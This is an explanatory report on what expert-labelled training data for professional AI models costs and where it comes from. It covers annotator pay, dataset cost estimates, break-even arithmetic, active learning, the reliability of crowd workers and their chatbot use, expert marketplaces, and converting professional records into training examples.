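Individual listings can go higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, mentions rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists. All of these are rates offered to workers, and a firm that hires through a platform also pays the platform's fee.

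The pay rates researchers report vary just as widely. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour through Surge AI to judge models' answers in mathematics and 30 other subjects. For *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) paid two Chinese law graduates with master's degrees $15 an hour to help build a test of how models handle incomplete legal questions. Both projects produced test sets, but the work resembles the labelling and correcting that training data requires.

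Yasunaga and colleagues dropped 20% of the knowledge and mathematics questions because a model's ten answers were all right or all wrong. This took no expert time, since the questions came with an answer key. Experts then read the reasoning behind the correct answers and found faults that led to the removal of another 40% of the samples, so each usable sample cost about 1.7 times as much as one review. Running any check a program can do before the experts start therefore saves expert time.

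The *LexPilot* accounts show where the hours went. Each of the two graduates worked 49 hours:

| Task | Hours per expert |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 800 student-written consultations for a preliminary study | 15 |
| Writing sample dialogues | 7 |
| Correcting the data for 432 court judgments | 12 |
| Checking the model that graded answers | 5 |
| Checking the model that played the client | 10 |

Only 19 of the 49 hours were spent writing or correcting the dataset. The corrections took a little over three minutes per judgment because a model had written the drafts. The graduates cost $1,470 and the students $560, for a total of $2,030. At $250 an hour, the graduates' 98 hours would have cost $24,500.

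### The $2 million and $5 million estimates

The best-known prices for expert datasets in law are much higher. Hendrycks and colleagues value CUAD at over $2 million, assuming that reviewers read each of its 9,283 pages at least four times, at 5 to 10 minutes a page and $500 an hour. This comes to between 3,100 and 6,200 hours, or $1.5 million to $3.1 million. Wang and colleagues value MAUD, the set of questions on merger agreements, at over $5 million, using the same rate and more than 10,000 hours of work. That is about 13 minutes and $105 for each of its 47,457 annotations.

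Both estimates use the rate that clients pay for lawyers, although law students did much of the work. For MAUD, three students labelled each item and an experienced lawyer verified the result. All of them were unpaid volunteers from a non-profit organisation. The estimates therefore measure what the hours would cost at a law firm's rates, not what anyone spent. At the median law rates in the table above, 10,000 hours would cost between $200,000 and $1.4 million, though the cheapest platforms might not have people who could do the work.

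The $500 rate makes sense for a law firm whose lawyers have more paying work than they can handle, since each hour of labelling costs the firm an hour's fee. If the lawyers would otherwise be idle, labelling costs much less.

*LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) repeats the CUAD calculation as the cost "to replicate" the dataset and attributes the work to over 40 lawyers, without mentioning that students also worked on it. Someone replicating CUAD could save a lot by dividing the work the same way. Students labelled the contracts first and searched for keywords to find clauses they had missed. They then sorted the labelled clauses by category, which makes inconsistencies easier to spot, and attorneys reviewed the sorted lists. Finally, a contract-review program suggested further clauses, and the team checked its suggestions until nearly all the new ones were wrong.

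In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) use replacement cost to argue, on moral grounds, that paying the people who produce training data should be a developer's largest expense. Developers train general models on trillions of words and pay most of the writers nothing. To estimate what that writing would cost, Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures, assuming that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. By this method the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, while its 15th edition actually cost $32 million. Even so, for all 64 models they studied, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much.

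This supports paying writers something more than it supports any particular amount. Many developers train on the same text, which people mostly wrote for other reasons, and developers would use less text if they had to pay for every word. Kandpal and Raffel themselves find that the data would cost three of ten companies more than a year's revenue.

A small expert dataset costs far more to produce than to train on. Muennighoff and colleagues trained for seven GPU-hours, which would cost $70 at $10 an hour. Having experts write the thousand training solutions would have cost $37,500, at 15 minutes per solution and $150 an hour.

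### A break-even calculation

Whether examples are worth buying depends on how many errors they prevent and what each error costs. Suppose a firm commissions 500 full demonstrations, such as short memos, that take an expert 1.5 hours each at $150 an hour. Review adds half as much again, so the multiplier is 1.5:

500 × 1.5 × $150 × 1.5 = $168,750

Suppose also that the share of documents with an error falls from 22% to 15%, and that another 500 examples would lower it to 14%. Over 100,000 documents, the two purchases compare as follows.

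| | First 500 examples | Next 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $168,750 | $168,750 |
| Error rate | 22% to 15% | 15% to 14% |
| Errors avoided in 100,000 documents | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per avoided error | $24 | $169 |
| Documents needed to break even if an error costs $50 | 48,000 | 338,000 |

The firm should buy only the first 500 examples if an error costs it $50. At $1,000 per error, it should buy both sets and consider a third.

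The 22% has to be the error rate of the best alternative, usually a general model with good instructions, or the calculation will overstate what the examples are worth. Another 250 cases for testing and for deciding when to stop training, at the same price each, would raise the total to $253,125 and the cost per avoided error to $36. With 200 test cases, the margin of error is typically five points either way, so the true gain could be anything from 2 to 12 points. On the original cost of $168,750, each avoided error would cost between $14 and $84.

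Experts could also spend their time checking the model's output. If checking a document takes five minutes, it costs $12.50, and when 22% of documents contain errors, experts will find one such document for every $57 spent, assuming they miss none. Training is cheaper at 100,000 documents, but checking is cheaper below about 42,000. Checking is also cheaper than adding a second 500 training examples. When 15% of documents contain errors, finding one costs about $83, compared with $169 to prevent one by training.

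The time per example matters even more than the hourly rate. Five-minute labels might work as well as the 1.5-hour demonstrations where only the model's verdicts are wrong. If they did, 500 labels would cost $9,375 with review, or $1.34 per avoided error.

### Choosing which cases to label

Most firms have more documents than their experts can label, so they can choose which to have labelled. In active learning, a model trained on the first few labels selects the unlabelled cases expected to improve it most, usually those where its predictions are least certain. Experts label these, the firm retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. Experts therefore spend little time on clauses the model already recognises.

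Repeatedly retraining a large model is expensive. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues avoided this in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) by choosing all the cases at the start, favouring those that the model was uncertain about, that differed from one another, or both. On tasks with written answers, they matched the performance of random selection at half the annotation cost. In the break-even example, that would save about $84,000 on the first 500 examples.

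Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, report savings of up to 80% with a rule simple enough for a spreadsheet. They sort the cases by type of task, give each type at least five examples, and set the number for type t according to the model's average confidence on it:

αₜ = C / confₜ

The constant C makes the total match the budget. With a budget of 110 examples and average confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three types of clause, the three types get 20, 30 and 60 examples. The researchers calculate confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. Long answers therefore tend to look less certain than short ones, and the rule is safest when the answers are of similar length. The researchers tested the rule on general collections of tasks, hiding the answers until it had chosen the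 questions, so the saving in a professional field could differ.

Others report larger reductions for different kinds of data. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the annotations on preference data, which record which of two answers is better. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) reports that Google reduced its training data by up to 10,000 times. A language model labelled a large pool of data, clustering found the confusing cases where its positive and negative labels overlapped, and experts labelled only those. Google started from a massive dataset, so its figure is a poor guide to how far a firm could cut a set of 500 examples.

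*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, notes that few people use active learning in practice because its gains are unreliable, it is sensitive to settings, and a model's uncertainty is hard to measure. Using fewer examples also doesn't always save expert time. Cases that confuse a model are often hard for people too, and if each takes an expert twice as long, halving the number of examples saves no time. The test cases should still be a random sample, because a score on unusually hard cases would underestimate the model's accuracy in ordinary use.

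Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, select from examples that already exist in full, so their method saves training time but not expert time. They represent the text before each token as a list of numbers, x, taken from the model's last layer. A matrix V records which directions the chosen examples already cover, and the method repeatedly adds the example that makes this quantity largest:

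log det(V + Σ x xᵀ)

In a toy case with two numbers per example, V starts as the identity matrix. Two near-identical clauses are at (2, 0), and an unusual one is at (0, 1). Choosing one of the similar clauses raises the determinant of V from 1 to 5. Adding the other similar clause would then raise it to 9, but adding the unusual clause would raise it to 10, so the method selects the unusual one.

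On artificial data, 1,000 examples chosen this way gave a maximum error as low as the best rival method did with 2,000. Deb and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on lines of Shakespeare chosen this way. GPT-4o rated its text better than text from a model trained on random lines in 56% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the number of lines.

The method might save expert time when each label is a single token. The text before that token is only the input, so a firm could score its clauses before a lawyer labels any of them. Deb and colleagues did not test this.

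### What exclusive examples are worth

Examples that competitors can't get are worth more than public ones, but only while they give the firm an advantage. Anyone can download CUAD, so it gives no firm a lead, and it makes sense to look for free datasets like it before commissioning labels. Ordinary professional judgement is also getting harder to keep exclusive, since the lawyers offered $400 an hour would be training general models that every firm can rent. A firm can keep its advantage with a record of how its own partners decide borderline cases, provided the record stays private. If outside experts help make it, the contract should bar them and their agency from reselling the examples.

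A firm can also sell access to its data. Kandpal and Raffel list publishers and platforms, including Wiley and Reddit, that have signed licensing agreements with model developers. The price has to make up for the advantage the firm loses, because competitors can use any model trained on the data.

Even private examples lose value as general models improve. Suppose the firm in the break-even example processes 50,000 documents a year, and its seven-point lead over the best general model shrinks steadily to nothing over two years. The lead averages 3.5 points, so the first 500 examples prevent 3,500 errors instead of 7,000, at a cost of $48 per error prevented. A small fine-tuned model may still be cheaper to run after its lead has gone, but at a saving of nine cents a document, it would take about 1.9 million documents to repay the cost of the expert labels.

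Zhang, Li and colleagues tested two legal models alongside current general ones. The models had to judge whether a client had given enough facts for a legal conclusion. LawLLM-7B, the legal model from 2024, scored 0.42 on a measure where random guessing would give about 0.5. LegalOne-8B, from 2026, scored 0.68, ahead of five much larger open general models but behind the three closed ones, which scored 0.70 to 0.72. The two legal models differ in more than age, so this is only weak evidence of how fast a specialised model falls behind.

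Labels can stay useful longer than the model trained on them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained several generations of models on the same CUAD labels. When set to find 80% of the relevant clauses, a 2018 BERT model highlighted passages that were relevant 8.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for a 2021 DeBERTa model. A firm that had bought those labels in 2018 could have matched the later model's accuracy by paying only for retraining.

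## Whether crowdsourced workers can supply professional judgement

A lawyer's label for a difficult clause can cost $50, not including the cost of checking it. On a crowdsourcing platform, where people do small online tasks for small payments, three workers' labels for one item can cost less than $2. Few platforms check whether these workers have professional credentials. But if several workers' labels could replace an expert's, a firm could afford thousands of examples instead of hundreds.

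There are several reasons to doubt that crowdsourced workers can supply professional judgement. People without professional training will often get a professional question wrong, and taking a majority vote doesn't help if most of the voters are wrong. A buyer who can't do the work can't recognise bad answers. Workers paid per item earn more by answering quickly, perhaps with a chatbot's help. And a firm can't send confidential documents to strangers. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and they don't apply to every task.

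### When voting helps

Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When five workers vote independently on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time if each worker is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. With 25 workers, the figures are 85% and 15%. Adding workers therefore makes the majority more accurate if each worker is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

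On some specialist questions, even capable outsiders do badly. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. Guessing would score 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. People who had a doctorate in the field or were studying for one scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes identified in retrospect.

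With four options, a vote can help even if most workers are wrong, as long as the right answer gets more votes than any single wrong one. If the outsiders' mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, five votes would raise their accuracy from 34% to about 40%. If half of them chose the same tempting wrong answer, adding votes would make that answer more likely to win.

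The GPQA result shows that non-experts with half an hour and a search engine can't always match people with years of training. But GPQA's writers set out to write questions that non-experts would get wrong, and much professional work is easier than that, so the result doesn't show that outsiders would fail at all of it.

### Mistakes that workers share

The voting formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to see when this fails. They write the label that worker i gives item j on occasion t as

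Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label, and βⱼ is error from the item itself, such as ambiguous wording that misleads everyone. The term ρᵢ covers the worker's lasting tendencies, including any lack of expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ covers passing slips from tiredness or distraction.

Averaging over many workers removes the slips but not βⱼ, which is the same for everyone. Averaging removes ρᵢ only to the extent that workers differ from one another. If none of them has read a contract, they will tend to make the same beginner's mistakes.

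Suppose every untrained worker misreads the same fifth of the clauses and gets 75% of the others right. Each worker is right 60% of the time, but adding more workers cannot raise the accuracy of the majority vote above 80%. The clauses that everyone misreads are likely to be the ones for which the firm most needed a lawyer.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined existing ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The crowd workers agreed with one another almost as well as the experts did (0.50 versus 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits graded scales). But the workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so a buyer who checked only whether the workers agreed would have accepted ratings that did not match expert judgement.

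The researchers also ran a new test on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers decided whether a statement was consistent with a short source text, and three of them judged each of 400 examples. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of 0.07), and the majority's labels were close to random. Even when all three workers called a statement consistent, it was inconsistent 38% of the time.

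The task required careful reading but no special knowledge, so it was not a professional one. Trained annotators had earlier reached an agreement of about 0.7 on three of the four datasets the examples came from, so poor attention and a lack of training explain the result better than a lack of expertise does. The result is a good reason not to buy labels from barely screened workers, but it is weak evidence on whether lay people can learn a professional judgement.

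### Checking work the buyer can't do

Nahum and colleagues got those poor results even after rejecting 49.2% of the submissions. They could spot bad work because each worker had to write a short explanation, and many were meaningless, copied from the text or inconsistent with the label. A company without a lawyer can't check explanations of legal labels this way. If it hires one, reading a clause and assessing three explanations will involve most of the work of labelling the clause. Bridgewater discovered how bad its vendors' labels were only after training models on them.

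A cheaper check is to hide items with known answers among the rest. *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments* (2019) describes a task in which each page of 21 items included one that professionals had already labelled. A lawyer could label 50 clauses once, and the firm could use them to test every worker. This catches careless workers, but it catches a shared misunderstanding only if the hidden items include difficult clauses. If most workers fail on those, the firm needs other people.

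Testing workers before hiring them also helps. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) gave ten experts and ten crowd workers short visual and sound tests with objective answers. The results predicted with 80% accuracy who would later be reliable at rating emotional engagement. The experts were still more reliable than the best crowd workers the researchers could hire.

### Answers from a chatbot

If a platform pays $1 for a summary, a worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer can earn more per hour than one who reads the text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested for this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, soon after ChatGPT became popular, by paying Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for the same task before such tools existed, and logged the workers' keystrokes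 as a further check. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries, but there were only 46 summaries, so the true share could have been well outside that range.

The same group (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then studied Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, and again put the share at about a third. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they asked some not to use a model and showed them the text as an image to prevent copying. Together, these measures reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

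By 2025, Prolific and Mechanical Turk differed widely in how many workers appeared to use a model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on both platforms, with the same entry requirements. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using a model. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk. Some who reported using a model may have been clicking at random, which would also make their answers unusable.

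Preventing crowdsourced workers from using a chatbot does not ensure that they do the work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now useless in other ways, such as "yes" in reply to a question that asked for an opinion.

Detection is also unreliable. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed model-written text. An unusually fast answer was one of the two signs they used most often, but the suspected model users in the drone survey typically took longer than other people. A worker who asks a chatbot which category a clause belongs to can also just select the category it gives, leaving no pasted text for the buyer to find.

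A chatbot's answer is not necessarily worse than the worker's own. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries classed as model-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but the model-written summaries were also much more alike. If five workers paste in answers from the same chatbot, the buyer pays for five judgements but gets roughly one independent judgement. The buyer also doesn't know which model the workers used or what they asked it, and could have asked a better model directly for less money.

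Votes may not be independent even without chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that they were working together or that one person was using several accounts. None of the Prolific participants had such addresses. The choice of platform therefore matters a great deal, and results from Mechanical Turk are a poor guide to crowdsourcing in general.

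Chatbots also make confidentiality harder to protect. The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources* notes that workers' use of them could raise privacy issues, since a worker who pastes a document into a chatbot passes it to another company. A law firm usually can't show client contracts to strangers anyway. It can use public contracts, such as those in CUAD, but these leave out the decisions of the firm's own partners. It can also remove names and other identifying details from its own contracts, but a person then has to check that nothing was missed.

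### Where crowds have done well

The best-known evidence in favour of crowdsourcing comes from Snow and colleagues (2008), who asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge the emotion in a sentence, the similarity of two words, whether one sentence followed from another, the order of events, and which sense of a word a sentence used. In its summary of the results, *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) reports that a few workers together could match an expert's quality on most of the five tasks. Matching an expert on emotion took four workers, and 7,000 emotion labels cost $2.

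Any fluent reader has years of practice at judging emotion or word meaning, so individual workers do better than chance and voting tends to cancel out their mistakes. This result doesn't carry over to questions most readers know nothing about.

Even in language tasks, some interpretation can be too hard for crowd workers to match experts, even when their labels are combined. *PO-EMO* (2020) reports that experts labelling emotions in poems agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.70, while the combined labels of ten crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.24. The experts also had closer supervision and continuing training, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

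Designing a task better can reduce the expertise it requires. In the 2019 project on programmers' comments, the researchers were looking for the sentence in each comment that summarised what a piece of code did. Writing such a summary takes a programmer, but workers who couldn't program could still remove the parts of a comment that obviously did something else. The researchers collected five answers for each piece of code so that they could take a vote.

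Wilson and colleagues (2016) tried something similar with websites' privacy policies, legal documents that most people find hard to read. They asked crowd workers specific questions about what a company did with personal data, rather than asking for an overall interpretation. They also tested highlighting the paragraphs most likely to contain the answer. They concluded that crowdsourcing could produce useful answers if carefully deployed. Finding out what a policy permits is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call contract analysis. Advising a company whether to adopt the policy would be counseling, which this method doesn't help with.

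Crowds have matched specialists at classifying skin lesions, after training and with pay that depended on accuracy. This success is more surprising because the task requires real medical judgement and can't be divided into simpler questions. A biopsy can establish what a lesion was, so people can practise on images with known answers and find out at once when they are wrong. Paying for accuracy also removes the incentive to rush.

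Feedback matters because written rules are rarely enough. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) describe how trainee annotators normally label sample texts, compare their labels with correct ones, and discuss the differences. The guidelines often omit what trainees learn this way.

Training doesn't make annotators equally reliable on every task, though. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven tasks to the same ten professional annotators from a vendor. For each task, all ten labelled about 50 trial items, asked questions and received clearer rules. Five of them then labelled each of 1,500 items, at about 8 cents per label.

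| Task | Categories | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting billing scenarios | 31 | 0.84 |
| Identifying medical terms | 22 | 0.82 |
| Sorting shopping images | 24 | 0.81 |
| Attributing images | 3 | 0.59 |
| Matching images with text | 3 | 0.56 |
| Sorting social texts | 15 | 0.45 |
| Assessing privacy of disease information | 2 | 0.39 |

The same people following the same procedure agreed well on some tasks and poorly on others. One medical task is near the top of the table and the other is at the bottom, so the medical subject doesn't explain the difference. The number of categories doesn't explain it either, since agreement was lowest on the task with only two. The annotators apparently recognised medical terms more consistently than they judged whether information about an illness was private. High agreement doesn't prove that they were right, and Ke and colleagues did not compare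 them with doctors or lawyers.

### Training on easy examples

Crowd labels might be useful even if workers can handle only the easy cases. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether a model that learns from easy examples also improves on hard ones. They compared three scores on the same hard questions, from a model given no examples, one given easy examples and one given hard examples. Their measure is the share of the possible gain that the easy examples provide:

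Share recovered = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones give. With Llama 2 70B and eight or ten examples in the prompt, this share was between 70% and 100%. The researchers used questions from school science, high-school and college science, trivia and grade-school mathematics, and defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and number of reasoning steps.

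Fine-tuning a small adapter on 160 examples gave results in the same range on three of the four datasets but did worse on hard mathematics problems.

Easy examples can even be a better use of the budget. If hard examples cost twice as much, the same money buys twice as many easy ones, and training on these gave a higher score on hard questions more often than not. On one test, easy examples also gave better results when 10% of their labels and 20% of the hard examples' labels were wrong. Assuming higher costs and more label errors for hard examples is realistic in professional work, where hard cases take longer and experts disagree about them.

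Hase and colleagues think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, as Zhou and colleagues argued for general conversation. If so, easy examples won't help with a firm's private rules. The gain also shrank when the examples were too easy. For college science questions, the share recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pre-training.

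A later study was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of models had done on each question, ignoring what people found hard. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

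A model is right half the time when its ability equals a question's difficulty, and 88% of the time when its ability is two units higher. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test levels widened, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original.

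The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty bore little relation to difficulty for models. Questions that are easy for people therefore probably include many that are hard for a model, which would explain why Hase's team saw better transfer. Difficulty for people is more relevant to a firm deciding who should label what, because it determines which cases a non-expert can get right.

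Still, SFT in particular may not generalize from easy cases to hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models on planning problems with more steps than the ones they had trained on. Every training method except plain SFT helped on these harder problems. Professional exceptions may be even harder to learn from easy cases. A thousand ordinary assignment clauses don't show what a firm does when an affiliate competes with the other party, so the model would have to infer it from what it already knows. Experts should therefore label some hard cases for training, and the test set must include hard cases too.

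### Choosing tasks for a crowd

Crowdsourced workers are most likely to succeed when a task can be split into questions that need no training, they can practise on cases with known answers, and a stranger can verify the result. The table applies these conditions to four tasks.

| Task | Splits into plain questions? | Known answers for practice? | Can a stranger verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a contract's effective date | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the text |
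| Naming the category of a clause | Partly | Yes, in CUAD | Partly |
| Classifying a skin lesion | No | Yes, from biopsies | No |
| Advising a client whether to accept a clause | No | Seldom | No |

A task can suit a crowd without meeting all three conditions. Classifying skin lesions meets only one, but the known answers let the organisers train workers, pay them for accuracy and measure how well the group does. Advising a client meets none, and adding workers or raising their pay wouldn't change that. A language model can already do many tasks that meet all three, so a firm should compare the price and accuracy of a crowd with those of a model before hiring a crowd.

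Some tasks may suit a combination of crdowdsourced workers and experts. *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts, reports a kappa of 0.79 between crowd and expert labels on 775 posts where the workers had largely agreed with one another. A firm could accept the crowd's labels where workers largely agree and send the other items to an expert.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 clauses and pays crowdsourced workers to label each one three times, at 48 cents per accepted label, the rate Nahum's team paid. The workers agree unanimously on 700. A lawyer charges $50 per clause to label the other 300, plus a random 70 of the unanimous ones as a check. The total is about $20,000, compared with $50,000 for having the lawyer label everything.

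Whether this is a good bargain depends on how many of the 630 clauses that no lawyer sees are mislabelled. If 5% of the unanimous labels are wrong, about 30 mistakes remain in the training data. If 38% are wrong, as with the statements that Nahum's workers unanimously called consistent, about 240 remain. The lawyer would find about 4 mistakes among the 70 checked clauses at the lower error rate and about 27 at the higher one. The firm should run this check on the first hundred or so clauses before paying for the rest.

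## Examples from professionals and from the records of their work

Some examples require professional judgement, such as how much risk a firm's client should accept, and adding more crowdsourced workers does not supply it. An organisation can get these examples by hiring professionals through an expert marketplace, asking its own staff, or collecting decisions that professionals have already made in their ordinary work.

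| Source | Quality | Speed | Rights | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired professionals | Trained in the field, but new to the firm's standards | Fast once recruited, since many can work at once | A contract can cover new work, but not files from earlier jobs | Outsiders see every case |
| The organisation's own staff | Know the standards, including unwritten ones | Slow, because they have other work | Usually belong to the employer | Cases stay inside |
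| Records of past work | Real decisions, with past mistakes and few reasons | Fast to collect, slower to clean | Clients, patients or former employers may have a claim | Depends on where the training happens and what the records reveal |

### Expert marketplaces

Expert marketplaces recruit people with professional credentials and sell the data they produce, mainly to AI developers. Mercor began in 2023 by matching foreign engineers with technology companies, and changed its business when developers kept asking for professionals to produce training data. It says about 30,000 people now work on its platform each week. In March 2026, The Verge and New York Magazine published a detailed report on this work, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. 凤凰网 published a Chinese version in October, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

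Applicants to Mercor answer an AI interviewer's questions about their CV on camera. Those who accept an offer sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. An interview may show that someone is a lawyer, but not that they would label a firm's clauses the way its partners would, so a buyer should still test candidates on cases whose answers it knows.

On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. The question and answer make a demonstration for SFT, and the list is a rubric. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Some workers also write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, or invent requests that current models can't handle. Lawyers, bankers or consultants do what Mercor calls world-building, in which they act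 as a team at an invented company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres. They produce a hundred or more files, including minutes and financial forecasts, and another team uses these to write difficult tasks for the model.

The work is unstable. A former journalist, whom the report calls Katya, joined a project that stopped two days later and never restarted. A later, nearly identical project paid $8 an hour less and allowed the same time per task, though she also had to find questions the model would fail. Almost everyone interviewed described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. New tasks could arrive at any hour, and workers rushed to claim them before they ran out. One worker waiting for details wrote, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not," in a message included in Almost Social (2026), a blog that quotes the English report.

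These conditions can also damage the data. Mercor's software records working time to the second, and Chris, a television writer, switched it off while reading instructions so that he would seem faster. A retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. She switched the software off, asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to make her questions harder for them, and had another chatbot make the text sound human. The marketplaces forbid using chatbots this way, and defend the monitoring as a way to prevent it. Interviews can't show how common the practice is, but a buyer who keeps cutting the time per task risks paying expert rates for work done by a chatbot.

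Workers usually don't know who the client is or what the data are for, so they can't ask what the client would want when a case is unclear. A firm that needs only a few hundred examples can avoid this problem by telling a few experts what the model will do and keeping the same people throughout.

Many of these workers are training models that could replace them. Katya had lost her writing work to ChatGPT, and Chris found that his former employer was using it to draft episodes of the programme he used to write. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some like the work. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) quotes Sara Kubik, a lawyer who trains models when her practice is quiet and finds it rewarding. She doesn't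 expect AI to replace lawyers, though she is less confident about some legal assistants.

### An organisation's own specialists

A firm's own lawyers know which risks its partners accept, and they can ask the partner who set a rule what it was for. But their time is limited. If each example takes 15 minutes, 400 examples take 100 hours, so five lawyers who can each spare two hours a week need ten weeks.

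Specialists who stay with a project can contribute more than labels. Chen and colleagues, who built the Thomson models at Thomson Reuters, report that their core team of experts became more useful as training went on. The experts found faults in data collection plans, proposed new training tasks, and had ideas that led to several datasets. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating a profession as one skill. A tax lawyer may be no better prepared than an outsider to label securities documents, even if they work at the same firm as securities lawyers.

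A team can save staff time by having several models apply the written rules first, then asking experts to revise only the rules on which the models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested this approach on tutoring transcripts. For each revision method, two experts each worked on six categories instead of the whole set of rules. The reference labels for the test still took a lot of work, because the experts had to discuss and agree on labels for 4,032 tutor utterances.

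### Turning a record into a training pair

Records are attractive because a professional has already done the work. To turn a record into a training pair, someone has to separate the information the professional had from what the professional decided or wrote. The information becomes the input, and the decision or writing becomes the output. The input must not contain the answer or anything the professional learned only later.

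| Record | Input | Output | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion that cites another | The passage and the cited passage | "Supports" or "contradicts" | How strong the support is |
| Filed contract | A provision without its heading | The heading, such as "Governing Laws" | Whether the provision is a good one |
| Edited draft | The first draft and the client's request | The final version | Why the lawyer changed it |
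| Clinical note | The history and test results | The diagnosis | What the doctor saw but didn't write down |
| Loan decision | The application | Whether the borrower repaid | What refused applicants would have done |

Chen and colleagues describe legal tests built in the first two ways. Lawyers put "see" before a citation that supports their point and "contra" before one that contradicts it, so a program can read the label from that word. GPT-4 scored only 0.41 on the resulting questions, where guessing would score about 0.3. The same method could supply training examples, but only where professionals leave such marks. Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACORD* that contract clauses don't cite one another, so nobody can use citations to work out which clause a lawyer would prefer.

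Their paper also shows that a record of edits alone leaves out the reasons for them. A lawyer corrected a model's draft of a clause limiting a seller's liability and explained the changes in notes. The draft capped liability at the price the buyer had paid, and the lawyer extended the cap to amounts still payable, because the buyer might pay late or only in part. In another note, the lawyer described a separate subsection for exceptions as "not wrong", just less usual. A firm's old drafts seldom have such notes. Training a model on the new wording alone makes it hard to distinguish a correction from a habit or from something the client asked for by telephone.

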